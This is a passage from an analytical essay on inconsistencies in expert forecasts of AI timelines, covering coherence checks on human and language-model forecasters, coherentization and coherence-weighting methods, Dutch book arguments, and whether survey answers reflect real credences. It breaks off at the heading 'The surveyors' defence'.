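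Contradictions between platforms are harder to remove. In autumn 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave an 85% chance that AI would pass the Turing test in a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor before 2030 (Barnett 2020, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*). A related market listed in Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* gave 52%. This gap is only a disagreement, and nobody can trade against a Metaculus forecast. But *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) reports that similar gaps persist even between real-money markets, because traders can't prove that two differently worded contracts are equivalent, or cancel one against the other.

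### Measuring incoherence as a trading profit

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used arbitrage to test language models as forecasters. They generated sets of related questions and put each question to a model separately, much as ESPAI puts HLMI and FAOL to separate groups. They then checked the answers against ten rules, including the entailment rule. Other rules require that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, and that two wordings of one question get the same answer.

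To measure a breach, they imagine a simple automated market that starts with the model's probabilities as its prices, and calculate the largest profit a trader could guarantee. If an event gets probability a, but another event that it entails gets a lower probability b, this profit is

−2 × ln[√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b))].

The profit is zero when a and b are equal. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. Giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60% produces a profit of about 0.01.

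The same formula puts the human forecasts on one scale:

| Forecasters | Event | What it entails | Guaranteed profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI respondents (averages) | HLMI within 20 years: 34.7% | FAOL within 20 years: 12.3% | 0.075 |
| Tournament AI experts (medians) | 15% growth by 2070: 15% | 15% growth by 2100: 5% | 0.030 |
| All tournament experts (medians) | 15% growth by 2070: 16% | 15% growth by 2100: 10% | 0.008 |
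| Superforecasters (medians) | 15% growth by 2070: 3.75% | 15% growth by 2100: 3% | 0.0004 |

ESPAI's contradiction is by far the largest, if HLMI entails FAOL. The others come from a different pair of questions, so they don't show how superforecasters would have answered the HLMI and FAOL questions.

The language models were often incoherent too. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the entailment check on 27% of question sets from forecasting platforms and 18% of those from news articles. It failed more than half the time when the second question only reworded the first. All the models date from 2024, so current ones may do much better. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists a result in which a language model had a Brier score of 0.108 over two rounds of questions, compared with 0.111 for the median superforecaster.

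More coherent models were usually more accurate, but the strength of the link depended on the rule. For questions from forecasting platforms, the correlation between a model's incoherence and its Brier score was 0.62 over all the rules, 0.92 for a rule about conditional probabilities and 0.51 for entailment. For news questions, the entailment correlation was only 0.21. Entailment is the check that matters most for AI timelines, and it predicts accuracy fairly weakly. More capable models also tend to be both more coherent and more accurate, which would produce some correlation even if coherence did nothing for accuracy.

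Paleka and colleagues tried to separate coherence from accuracy by adjusting GPT-4o mini's answers to make them more coherent. The adjusted answers passed more of the checks used to adjust them, but did not reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything would also pass several of the checks.

### Skill, rewards and related questions

Skill probably explains why superforecasters and regular forecasters differed in their forecasts about Syria. Both groups were scored the same way, so rewards can't explain the difference. Nobody saw the question for both time periods, so a hint from the other version can't explain it either. Superforecasters worked in teams with one another, though, so some of their skill may have come from teamwork.

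Rewards seem to matter less. The superforecasters who took part in both the tournament and the follow-up survey gave a median chance of 2.75% for growth above 15% by 2100 in the tournament, and 3% in the survey, which offered no reward. The tournament's forecasts about Bostrom may be orderly more because of the question's format than because of rewards, since it is easy to give rising probabilities when one question asks about three dates. Reciprocal scoring doesn't directly reward coherence, because forecasters who expect the others to be incoherent do best by giving the same incoherent answers.

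Rewards have a more obvious effect in a market, where one trader who notices a contradiction can correct the price for everyone. This makes prices more coherent than individual traders' beliefs, but not necessarily more accurate than good forecasters. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the project's markets beat ordinary teams by about 20%, but that teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15% to 30%. The chance to revise forecasts helps only people who return to them, and many Metaculus users may not.

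Seeing related questions together helps people answer consistently if they recognise the relation. In the tournament's follow-up survey, the same people answered both growth questions, and the medians still conflicted, probably because one question was labelled as being about AI. ESPAI respondents had even less help, since none of them saw both HLMI and FAOL or could revise an answer later, and their payment didn't depend on accuracy. Nobody seems to have given ESPAI's two questions to separate random groups of superforecasters. Doing so would show how much of the 69-year gap comes from the questions and how much from the people answering them.

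## Correcting incoherent forecasts by calculation

Arithmetic alone can remove the conflicts from AI researchers' existing answers, though finding out why the answers conflict would take new surveys. Coherentization does this by replacing a set of incoherent probabilities with the nearest coherent set. Researchers have tested it on forecasts of share prices, basketball games and elections, but apparently never on AI timelines.

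### The nearest coherent pair

Suppose a survey's average answers give high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by a certain year and full automation of labor (FAOL) a 20% chance. If HLMI entails FAOL, these answers conflict.

Many coherent pairs could replace them, including 20% for both and 50% for both. The nearest is usually found by squaring the change in each probability and choosing the coherent pair with the smallest total. Here that pair is 35% and 35%, which moves each answer by 15 percentage points and gives a total of 0.15² + 0.15², or 0.045. Raising FAOL to 50% and leaving HLMI unchanged would also remove the conflict, but the total would be twice as large, at 0.09. When only two probabilities are in the wrong order, the nearest coherent pair sets both to their average.

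Brier scores, where lower is better, show what the correction achieves.

| By that year | Total score for 50% and 20% | Total score for 35% and 35% | Change in HLMI's score | Change in FAOL's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both arrive | 0.89 | 0.845 | 0.25 to 0.4225 | 0.64 to 0.4225 |
| Neither arrives | 0.29 | 0.245 | 0.25 to 0.1225 | 0.04 to 0.1225 |
| Only FAOL arrives | 0.89 | 0.545 | 0.25 to 0.1225 | 0.64 to 0.4225 |

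The correction improves the two forecasts' total score whatever happens, so it is worth making even for someone who knows nothing about AI. But it makes the HLMI forecast worse if both milestones arrive, and the FAOL forecast worse if neither does. Most people quote only the HLMI date, and the correction isn't guaranteed to improve that forecast.

### Why the total always improves

The reason is clear when each pair of probabilities is plotted as a point, with HLMI on the horizontal axis and FAOL on the vertical. The three possible outcomes are corners of a square: neither arrives (0, 0), both arrive (1, 1), or only FAOL arrives (0, 1). The coherent pairs fill the triangle between these corners, and the total Brier score is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner for the actual outcome.

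The point for 50% and 20% lies outside the triangle, below its long side. Moving it straight to the nearest point of the triangle brings it closer to all three corners. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance to each of the two corners on the long side falls by 0.045, the squared length of the move, and the squared distance to the third corner falls by more.

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti established the result for squared errors. Predd, Osherson and colleagues proved it for every continuous proper scoring rule in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007). A scoring rule is proper if people get the best expected score only by stating what they believe. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, someone who believes an event is 60% likely expects a score of 0.24 for answering 60% and 0.2425 for answering 65%. Absolute error is not proper, because the same person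 would expect 0.48 for answering 60% and a better score, 0.47, for answering 65%.

For any proper rule of this kind, every incoherent set of forecasts can be replaced by a coherent set with a better total score in every possible outcome, which is not true of any coherent set. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2021) showed that a condition weaker than continuity is enough for this result.

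Some ways of making forecasts coherent can worsen the total. For example, raising FAOL to 50% to match HLMI worsens it from 0.29 to 0.50 if neither milestone arrives. *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2022) makes the general point that only certain ways of becoming less incoherent guarantee better accuracy.

### Other distances and other weights

The nearest coherent pair depends on how one measures distance. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, compare several measures. One corresponds to the logarithmic scoring rule, which penalises confident mistakes very heavily. When two probabilities should be equal, correcting them with this measure means taking the geometric mean of their odds instead of averaging the probabilities. The odds for 50% and 20% are 1 and 0.25, and their geometric mean is 0.5, so the corrected probability is 33% instead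 of 35%.

That difference is trivial here, but it becomes enormous for very small probabilities. For example, the public's median estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI was 2% when given as a percentage but 1 in 30 million when given as odds. If both numbers describe the same event, their ordinary average is 1%, while the geometric mean of the odds is about 1 in 38,000. Both corrections satisfy the rules of probability, so those rules can't be used to choose between them.

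Weights matter more for HLMI and FAOL. The method in Osherson and Vardi's *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance* (2006) pools every answer from every person and finds the coherent set closest to all of them, so a question counts for more if more people answered it. In 2023, about 1,700 people answered the HLMI question and 774 the FAOL question. With those weights, the corrected chance in the example is about 41% instead of 35%. The guarantee then applies only to a total that weights the two forecasts the same way. If neither milestone arrived, the unweighted total would get worse, rising from 0.29 to 0.33.

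Weighting by sample size makes sense when small samples cause the errors. Hess and Levine show that if each expert has watched a number of independent trials and reports how often the event happened, this weighting, with a suitable measure of distance, gives the statistically most likely probabilities. But the gap between HLMI and FAOL comes mainly from the questions, so asking another thousand people about HLMI wouldn't make "every task" a better description of human-level AI than "all occupations". Equal weights are easier to defend, although they are also a judgment call.

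The corrected forecast also depends on which other questions a survey includes. Suppose respondents also gave a 20% chance that machines could do a surgeon's job by that year, and the same chance for an AI researcher's job. HLMI entails both, so the nearest coherent set of forecasts gives all four milestones 27.5%, the average of 50%, 20%, 20% and 20%. With ten such occupations as well as FAOL, the figure would be 22.5%. Survey designers could therefore move the corrected HLMI date later by asking about more jobs that seem hard to automate. One could give the occupations a fixed total weight, but someone would have to choose it.

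With several respondents, the result can also depend on whether we correct the answers before or after averaging them, as *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) discusses. If one person gives HLMI 60% and FAOL 20%, and another gives HLMI 20% and FAOL 60%, the averages are 40% and 40%, which need no correction. But if we correct the first person's answers to 40% and 40% before averaging, the result is 30% for HLMI and 50% for FAOL. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), nobody answered both the HLMI and FAOL questions, so only the averages can be corrected.

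### What the numbers leave out

The right correction depends on why the answers differ. If the HLMI group overlooked hard jobs, their 50% should fall to 20%. If the questions about particular occupations made the FAOL group too cautious, their 20% should rise to 50%. If respondents took "task" to mean a short, well-defined assignment, the answers don't conflict, and neither should change. The calculation gives 35% in all three cases, because it uses only the two numbers and the assumption that HLMI entails FAOL.

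If that assumption is wrong and HLMI arrives without FAOL, the correction worsens the total score from 0.29 to 0.545, a loss more than five times as large as the guaranteed gain of 0.045. Someone who puts the chance of that outcome below 15% should still expect the correction to help on average. But anyone who really believes the original 50% and 20% must give HLMI at least a 30% chance of arriving without FAOL, and so should expect equal probabilities to score worse.

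### Students, basketball fans and homeowners

People's forecasts contain many contradictions. In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues asked college students how likely simple and complex weather events were. No student's answers were fully coherent, although there were coherent probabilities close to them.

Osherson and Vardi tested their method on 1,598 forecasts about shares made by MBA students. Finding the nearest coherent set can be extremely slow when the events are logically complicated, and their program took hours. In *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues describe a faster method that corrects small groups of related forecasts in turn, which handled the same forecasts in about 10 seconds.

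They then applied it to five sets of forecasts. Each person had estimated the chances of 10 simple events and 24 combinations, such as "A and B" or "A or not B". The researchers compared the Brier scores of the original answers with three alternatives:

| Topic | People | Original answers | Each person made coherent | Simple average of the panel | Whole panel made coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
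| Share prices (MBA students) | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators (students) | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| A basketball game (fans) | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Another basketball game (fans) | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| House prices and pollution (homeowners) | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Making each person's forecasts coherent reduced the scores by 9% to 19%. The theorem guaranteed some reduction, but not its size. The original forecasts about shares and houses were worse than answering 50% to every question, which scores 0.25.

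Published AI timelines already average many people's answers, so the relevant comparison is with the simple average. Making the whole panel's forecasts coherent improved on that average by only 3% to 14%. The gain was largest for shares, where the questions covered three times as many basic events as in the other sets, so fewer people had probably judged each one. Correcting averages of hundreds of answers, like ESPAI's, may improve them less.

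The researchers also used a measure that the theorem doesn't cover, the average probability given to events that happened minus the average for events that didn't. Making each person's forecasts coherent raised it in all five sets, for example from 0.064 to 0.109 for shares. This suggests that the correction helped separate likely events from unlikely ones. In four of the five sets, making the whole panel's forecasts coherent together gave a lower figure than correcting each person's separately, so combining people's forecasts didn't clearly add to this benefit.

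The same paper shows that averaging coherent forecasts can produce a contradiction if people choose which questions to answer. Suppose Alice gives an event a 20% chance but doesn't estimate the chance that it and a second event both happen. Bob skips the first question but answers 40% to the second, and Chris answers 0% to both. Each person is coherent, but the averages are 10% for the first event and 20% for both events happening. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, a later paper from the same group, presents a method for panels whose members skip questions. ESPAI largely avoids the problem because software assigns the questions at random and few people skip them.

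### Giving coherent people more weight

Instead of only correcting incoherent answers, organisers can give less weight to the people who gave them. A common formula is

weight = e^(−β × d),

where d is the distance between a person's answers and the nearest coherent set, and β sets how severe the penalty is. A perfectly coherent person has a weight of 1. With β at 5, someone who gave HLMI 50% and FAOL 20% would have a d of 0.21 (the square root of 0.045) and a weight of about 0.35.

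The largest test used forecasts of the 2008 US presidential election. In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, Wang and colleagues (2011) analysed nearly half a million estimates from about 16,000 people. They weighted people by two measures of credibility, one of them coherence, and got significantly more accurate forecasts than by making the estimates coherent without weighting.

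In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski and colleagues (2013) tried the method on questions with known answers. Fifty-eight psychology students considered four statements on each of 60 topics and gave the probability that each statement was true. For one topic, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. Adjusting the answers and giving more weight to the more coherent students improved on a simple average by up to 30%.

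Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalysed these answers to see why weighting works. They made everyone's answers coherent before averaging, so that any further gain had to come from the weights. Weighting then reduced the average error by up to 21%. In a second dataset, where 2,858 people calculated probabilities from statistics about two species of turtle, it reduced the error by up to 38%.

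Coherence seems to be linked to accuracy for different reasons in the two tasks. The turtle problems have answers that follow from the rules of probability, so people who apply the rules correctly are both coherent and accurate. In the moon question, coherence is a sign of knowledge. Someone who knows that it was Armstrong will give 100% to Armstrong, 0% to Aldrin and 100% to "one or the other", which is coherent even if they have never heard of the rules.

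This also explains an odd result in Karvetski and colleagues' data. Weighting worked better when related statements were far apart in the questionnaire than when they were next to each other. People who don't know the answer can still make their numbers fit together when the statements are adjacent, but with 59 other questions in between, those who remain coherent are more likely to know the answer.

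The weights can also give more influence to people who know nothing. Someone who answers 50% to everything passes the check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Karvetski and colleagues got better results by ignoring that check and using one that such people fail. Someone who answers 50% for Armstrong and 50% for Aldrin should answer 100% for "one or the other", but these people answer 50% again. Only four people in the turtle data answered 50% throughout, but they made the combined answer slightly less accurate when groups were large and penalties for incoherence were severe.

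An entailment check has the same weakness. A researcher who has no idea when AI will reach human level passes it by entering 50% for both HLMI and FAOL, and so does one who is wrongly certain that neither will ever arrive.

### Intelligence analysts and random numbers

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested the methods on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. The analysts judged which of four fictional tribes a person belonged to. They knew the size of each tribe and how common 12 characteristics were in it, such as speaking a certain language. Half of them used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a structured technique that intelligence agencies recommend.

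The person had to belong to exactly one of four tribes, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%. They added up to 177% on average among analysts who used the technique and 154% among the others. When the question grouped the tribes into friendly and hostile, the two probabilities added up to nearly 100%. The technique therefore didn't prevent the familiar tendency to give a higher total probability when the possibilities are listed separately.

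The researchers compared the analysts' answers with probabilities calculated from the statistics, which were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%. The average error was 23 percentage points. Making each analyst's answers add up to 100% reduced it to 15 points, and averaging the answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9. Giving the coherent analysts more weight did slightly worse than weighting all analysts equally.

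Those are large improvements, but purely random answers improved too. Making them add up to 100% cut their average error from 33 points to 21, and averaging then helped them about as much as it helped the analysts' answers. Most of the analysts' gain therefore came from removing obvious excess and noise, not from uncovering hidden knowledge. Giving each tribe 25% would have produced an error of 13.5 points, slightly less than the typical analyst's error after correction.

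The analysts did know something, however. Combining answers from more of them steadily improved their ranking of the tribes, while combining random answers did not. The corrections could only bring out knowledge the analysts already had.

### Coherence as a sign of forecasting skill

Whether coherent people tend to be accurate is a separate question from whether correcting incoherent answers helps. Studies from the 1980s and 1990s found no consistent link between coherence and accuracy. Collins and colleagues argue that those studies were too small to find one and measured coherence and accuracy in ways that didn't match. Errors in opposite directions cancelled out in the measure of coherence but added up in the measure of accuracy.

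Later studies mostly found a link between coherence and accuracy. In *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022) asked novices, occasional players and experts to estimate probabilities in poker and in an equivalent problem about drawing from an urn. Both the more coherent groups and the more coherent individuals were more accurate. But poker probabilities follow from the rules of probability, unlike the date of human-level AI.

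*Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) presents a questionnaire that tests how well people understand and apply rules of probability, including the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. People who scored higher on the questionnaire made more accurate forecasts in three forecasting tournaments that offered rewards. Their scores predicted accuracy better than any other personal or demographic measure in the study.

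The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a broader test that includes probabilistic reasoning, extending patterns and updating on new evidence. According to the newsletter article *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, such tasks explain around 40% of the differences in people's forecasting performance, and adding some real forecasting questions raises this to more than 60%. The test is better at identifying poor forecasters than at picking out the best. The same seems plausible for tests of coherence. Someone who gives human-level AI a lower probability of arriving by a later date than by an earlier one has probably misunderstood something, but people can avoid this mistake and still know little about AI.

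Even if coherence is linked to accuracy, trying to be coherent may not be the best use of people's effort. *Accuracy and Coherence*, published by BSPS, argues that people with limited time and attention may have to accept some incoherence for the sake of accuracy. An AI researcher with a minute for each question might forecast more accurately by thinking about the state of robotics than by checking every answer against the previous ones.

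### Applying the methods to AI timelines

Nobody seems to have used coherentization or coherence weighting on a survey of AI timelines. Adamczewski's merged forecast, which reaches 50% in 2073, is close to the simplest correction. It gives the HLMI and FAOL groups equal weight, but takes the median probability for each year instead of the mean. ESPAI's organisers also make a correction of this kind when they average the two framings, since two different probabilities for the same event are incoherent and their average is the nearest coherent answer.

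In the 2023 survey's fixed-years framing, respondents on average gave HLMI a 34.7% chance of arriving within 20 years and FAOL a 12.3% chance. The simplest correction replaces these figures with the nearest coherent pair, 23.5% for both. If HLMI entails FAOL, this improves the total Brier score by at least 0.025. The score falls by 19% (from 0.136) if neither arrives by 2043, but by only 2% (from 1.196) if both do.

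Anyone making this correction would also first have to decide how to treat the disruption clause in the HLMI question. If respondents saw a 10% chance of a disruption that would rule out HLMI, their overall probability for HLMI would be 31.2%, and the corrected figure for both milestones would be 21.8%.

Coherence weighting is harder to apply because it needs at least two linked answers from each person, preferably linked by a condition that is hard to satisfy. Most ESPAI respondents answered some linked questions, but few would fail a consistency check on them. Almost anyone will put laundry folding before HLMI, so getting that order right doesn't distinguish good forecasters from bad ones. The organisers already weight answers crudely by discarding those whose probabilities fall over time, but they still count the same people's other answers in full.

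Coherence is also a weaker sign of knowledge here than in the moon question. Many people know who first walked on the moon, which makes their answers both coherent and right, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about when HLMI will arrive. A respondent whose dates are consistent may only have thought harder about consistency, or may have derived every answer from one mistaken idea about the pace of AI.

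Errors that respondents share are the biggest limitation. Averaging removes errors that point in different directions, but ESPAI's averages already cover hundreds of people, so they already have most of that benefit. When two answers are in the wrong order, the corrected figure always lies between them. If researchers underestimate AI in general, both answers may be too low, in which case the corrected figure will be too low as well. Coherentization also doesn't change forecasts that are wrong but consistent. For example, the outdated forecasts for simple Python code and history essays still put both before HLMI, so the calculation would not change them.

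The tests also used questions with known answers, or events that people could check within months. Researchers can't yet test the methods on forecasts of HLMI, but they could test them on milestones that AI has since reached. The 2023 data still contain other answers from the people who gave falling probabilities. Comparing those answers with other people's would show whether this kind of incoherence goes with worse forecasts about AI. Only about ten of those answers remain for each task, so the comparison would have to combine many tasks.

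## Whether incoherent answers can be read as credences

A researcher who gives high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years may not have believed this before the survey. She may have made up a number because she was asked for one. If so, there may be no belief to correct, yet methods for correcting forecasts by calculation treat her answer as a belief worth adjusting.

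People can hold a belief before anyone asks them about it. Most people believe that a piano weighs more than a bicycle, though few have ever considered the matter, and they would give the same answer however someone asked. A useful way to test whether a researcher's AI timeline reflects such a belief is to check whether other reasonable ways of asking would have produced much the same answer. The test applies to individuals' answers, since "50% by 2047" is an average that perhaps nobody believes.

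### What a credence is

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti identified credences with betting prices. On his account, a researcher has a 50% credence in HLMI by 2047 if she would be equally willing to buy or sell, for 50 cents, a contract that pays $1 if HLMI arrives by then. This definition is clear, but her price would not match her belief if she disliked gambling or expected to die before the contract paid.

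In a 1926 essay, the philosopher Frank Ramsey showed that if someone's preferences follow certain rules, we can describe that person as having credences that obey the laws of probability. Ramsey's 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, replaces the essay's psychological reading of probability with a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility (the value of each outcome weighted by its probability). If credences are a feature of how someone's choices fit together, a number typed into a survey is only indirect evidence of a credence. Better evidence would be whether the researcher starts projects that HLMI would soon make pointless.

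Eriksson and Hajek, in *What are degrees of belief?* (2007), argue that accounts of credence based on bets and preferences fail. For example, a monk who has given up all desires has no preferences between bets, but he can still think rain more likely than snow. They conclude that "degree of belief" is a basic concept that we shouldn't try to define in other terms. On this view, survey answers can be fallible evidence of credences, just as bets and choices can, so it is hard to prove that a researcher had no credence at all.

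### A bet on both milestones

The Dutch book argument is the best-known argument that credences should obey the rules of probability. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2050 and full automation of labor (FAOL) a 20% chance, although HLMI entails FAOL. If she prices bets by her credences, she will consider $50 a fair price for a contract that pays $100 if HLMI arrives by 2050, and $20 a fair price for a similar contract on FAOL. A bookmaker sells her the HLMI contract and buys the FAOL contract from her at those prices, so she pays $30 more than she receives.

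| By 2050 | She receives for HLMI | She pays out for FAOL | Her result, including the $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither arrives | $0 | $0 | −$30 |
| Both arrive | $100 | $100 | −$30 |
| Only FAOL arrives | $0 | $100 | −$130 |

Each trade is fair by her own probabilities, but together they guarantee her a loss. A set of bets like this is called a Dutch book. Similarly, a trader can lock in a profit when market prices are incoherent. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that if someone's prices obey the rules of probability, no finite set of bets at those prices can guarantee a loss.

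The argument is weak as a practical warning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists several objections. The researcher can refuse to bet, or may never meet such a bookmaker. If a bookmaker took the opposite side of both trades, the researcher would be certain to win. Bets that are acceptable separately may also be unacceptable together. Someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might risk $2 on either of two bets, but not on both.

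Ramsey was more concerned with inconsistency than with money. If someone's credences broke the rules, he wrote, "his choice would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered". *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, a paper by the philosopher David Christensen, makes a similar point without mentioning bets. Someone who believes P but disbelieves "P or Q" is inconsistent, and someone who believes P more strongly than "P or Q" seems to make a similar mistake. If HLMI entails FAOL, FAOL is equivalent to "HLMI, or FAOL without HLMI", so rating HLMI as more likely than FAOL is a mistake of this kind.

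Incoherence is a fault in a researcher's beliefs, and it doesn't suggest that she has none. Someone who thinks a meeting is on Tuesday and also that it is on the 5th, when the 5th is a Wednesday, has two beliefs that can't both be true. But the Dutch book argument doesn't show that survey respondents have credences either, because it assumes that people have them and use them to price bets.

### Real but imperfect credences

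The most generous reading of the survey is that researchers have real credences but haven't made them consistent. Perfect coherence is hard to achieve because it requires certainty about every logical truth, including those nobody has proved. In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a standard for limited reasoners that depends on what a person knows about the logical connections between claims. By that standard, a researcher who has never compared HLMI with FAOL could reasonably give them 50% and 20%. Once she has seen both definitions, she no longer has this excuse unless she interprets "task" narrowly.

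Julia Staffel argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) that incoherence comes in degrees and that people benefit from reducing it even if they can't eliminate it. One way to measure incoherence is by the guaranteed loss. If the researcher changed her answers from 50% and 20% to 40% and 30%, her guaranteed loss would fall from $30 to $10. Her total Brier score would also improve whatever happened, for the same reason that making her answers fully coherent improves it.

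If this reading is right, she would give much the same answer to the same question a few weeks later. If she saw both questions, she would notice the conflict and settle on new answers, and her plans would roughly match her dates. The only published evidence on repeated answers comes from the 49 people who answered the HLMI question in both 2016 and 2019. It can't show whether this reading is right, because the group was small and people can change their minds in three years.

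### Ranges of probability

A researcher may also have a real opinion that isn't precise enough for a single number. Many philosophers represent such an opinion, called an imprecise credence, as a set of probabilities. Someone might think a fair coin has exactly a 50% chance of landing heads, but put the chance that one unknown chess player beats another anywhere from 20% to 80%. Similarly, she might find many different probability curves for HLMI equally reasonable. Even if each curve is coherent, she can give conflicting answers if different questions prompt her to pick different curves.

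Suppose one person would have given the average 2023 answers for both milestones, a 34.7% chance of HLMI within 20 years and a 12.3% chance of FAOL. Her range of acceptable probabilities for HLMI must then reach at least 34.7%. FAOL is at least as likely as HLMI on every curve she accepts, so her range for FAOL must reach that high too. By the same reasoning, both ranges must extend down to 12.3% or lower. If she instead gave the median answers for a 50% chance, she would have to accept both 20 years and 70 years for each milestone. That range is very wide, but not absurd for technology that nobody has seen.

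Someone whose opinion is a range of probabilities could avoid a Dutch book, because she would buy a contract only at or below the bottom of her range and sell one only at or above the top. If asked again, she might give a different number in that range. If she saw both answers together, she would probably say that either was acceptable and that she would rather give a range.

This explanation's main weakness is that it doesn't account for the direction of the gap, which was the same in all three published rounds. Something else, such as the preceding questions about surgeons and truck drivers, must influence which part of the range respondents choose. A wide enough range is also compatible with almost any pair of answers, so the contradictions are only weak evidence that people hold imprecise credences.

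### Coherent beliefs and noisy answers

Perhaps researchers have precise, coherent beliefs but report them inaccurately. If the errors are random, a person's repeated answers would scatter around a stable value, and averaging them would recover it. The person's decisions would follow the underlying belief more closely than they would follow any one answer.

Random error can't explain the large gaps between groups, though, because averaging hundreds of answers removes most of it. Errors that pull probabilities towards 50% can't explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL either.

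Averaging researchers' answers would not remove a bias that affects everyone in the same direction. Researchers might have coherent beliefs that one question leads them to overstate and another to understate. But nobody has an independent measure of those beliefs, so there is no way to tell which question distorts the answers less. If the answers change with every wording, it is also hard to tell whether researchers have a belief at all.

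### Answers made up on the spot

Political scientists have long suspected that many survey answers don't reflect existing opinions. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse compared Americans' answers to the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. On the least familiar question, about government involvement in housing and electric power, answers four years apart agreed about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, agreement would have been lower over the longer gap. Converse concluded that some people had firm opinions and the rest answered almost at random. He called the latter's answers "non-attitudes".

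People often answer survey questions even when they can't have an opinion. In a 1980 study by George Bishop and colleagues, about a third of respondents gave their view on repealing the "Public Affairs Act", which the researchers had invented. So although AI researchers answered on average 96% of the questions they saw, this doesn't show that they had already formed views.

John Zaller and Stanley Feldman offered a less extreme explanation in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992). They argue that people hold many considerations, often conflicting, and answer by averaging whichever come to mind. Suppose half of a researcher's considerations suggest that human-level AI is 15 years away and the other half suggest 75. If a question about tasks brings to mind four of the first kind and one of the second, she will answer 27 years. If a question about occupations brings to mind one of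 the first and four of the second, she will answer 63. If both questions brought to mind equal numbers of each, she would answer 45 both times.

Earlier questions can strongly affect what people consider when they answer later ones. In a 1948 survey, 37% of Americans said the United States should admit Communist reporters when this question came first, but 73% said so when it followed a question about whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters. The questions about particular jobs may have influenced answers about FAOL similarly.

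The form of the answer can also affect what people say. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971 that people often chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but then put a higher price on the bet they had rejected. Many psychologists conclude that people construct such preferences while answering. Forecasts of AI timelines also change when people give years instead of probabilities.

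### How much respondents had thought about it

Only 7.6% of ESPAI respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the timing of HLMI, which suggests most had never worked out a probability for a particular year.

But someone can have a view without having thought about the subject a great deal. AI Impacts describes the answer options for a parallel question, about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines: "a great deal" meant the topic had been a particular interest, and the next option down, "a lot", meant the person had thought enough to have their own views. If the question about timing used the same descriptions, more than 7.6% of respondents thought they had a view.

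Respondents also seem not to have compared dates with one another much. When 671 of them estimated how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, 44% chose "not much" and only 10% chose "a lot". But the forecasts varied very widely, so some people with unusual views must have thought their views were typical. That mistake is easier to make if researchers seldom discuss exact dates.

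The answers aren't random, though. Grace and colleagues compared respondents from the two conferences in the earlier survey with those from the four venues added in 2023. The two groups' 50% dates differed by only about three months for HLMI and about six years for FAOL. Converse's non-attitudes alone would not explain why large groups give such similar answers to the same question but such different answers to another. Zaller and Feldman's theory does, because the same wording tends to bring the same considerations to mind.

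The four readings predict different results if someone questions the same researchers again:

| What the answers are | Same question a few weeks later | After seeing both questions | In decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real but imperfect credences | Much the same answer | A lasting revision | Plans roughly match the stated dates |
| Points from a wide range | Different answers within the range | Both answers seem acceptable | Plans avoid relying on one date |
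| Noisy reports of coherent beliefs | Answers scatter around a stable value | Slips disappear | Plans match the average answer |
| Answers made up on the spot | Answers depend on the context and recent news | New answers, which may change again | Little effect |

Nobody seems to have checked whether researchers' plans match their answers. Judging by the other evidence, most respondents probably made up their exact dates while answering, based on vaguer opinions they already held. A researcher may have believed for years that human-level AI is a serious possibility within her lifetime without favoring an estimate of 20 years over one of 40. The small group who had thought a lot about timing may well have more definite credences, but the paper doesn't report whether the wording affected them less.

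### The surveyors' defence

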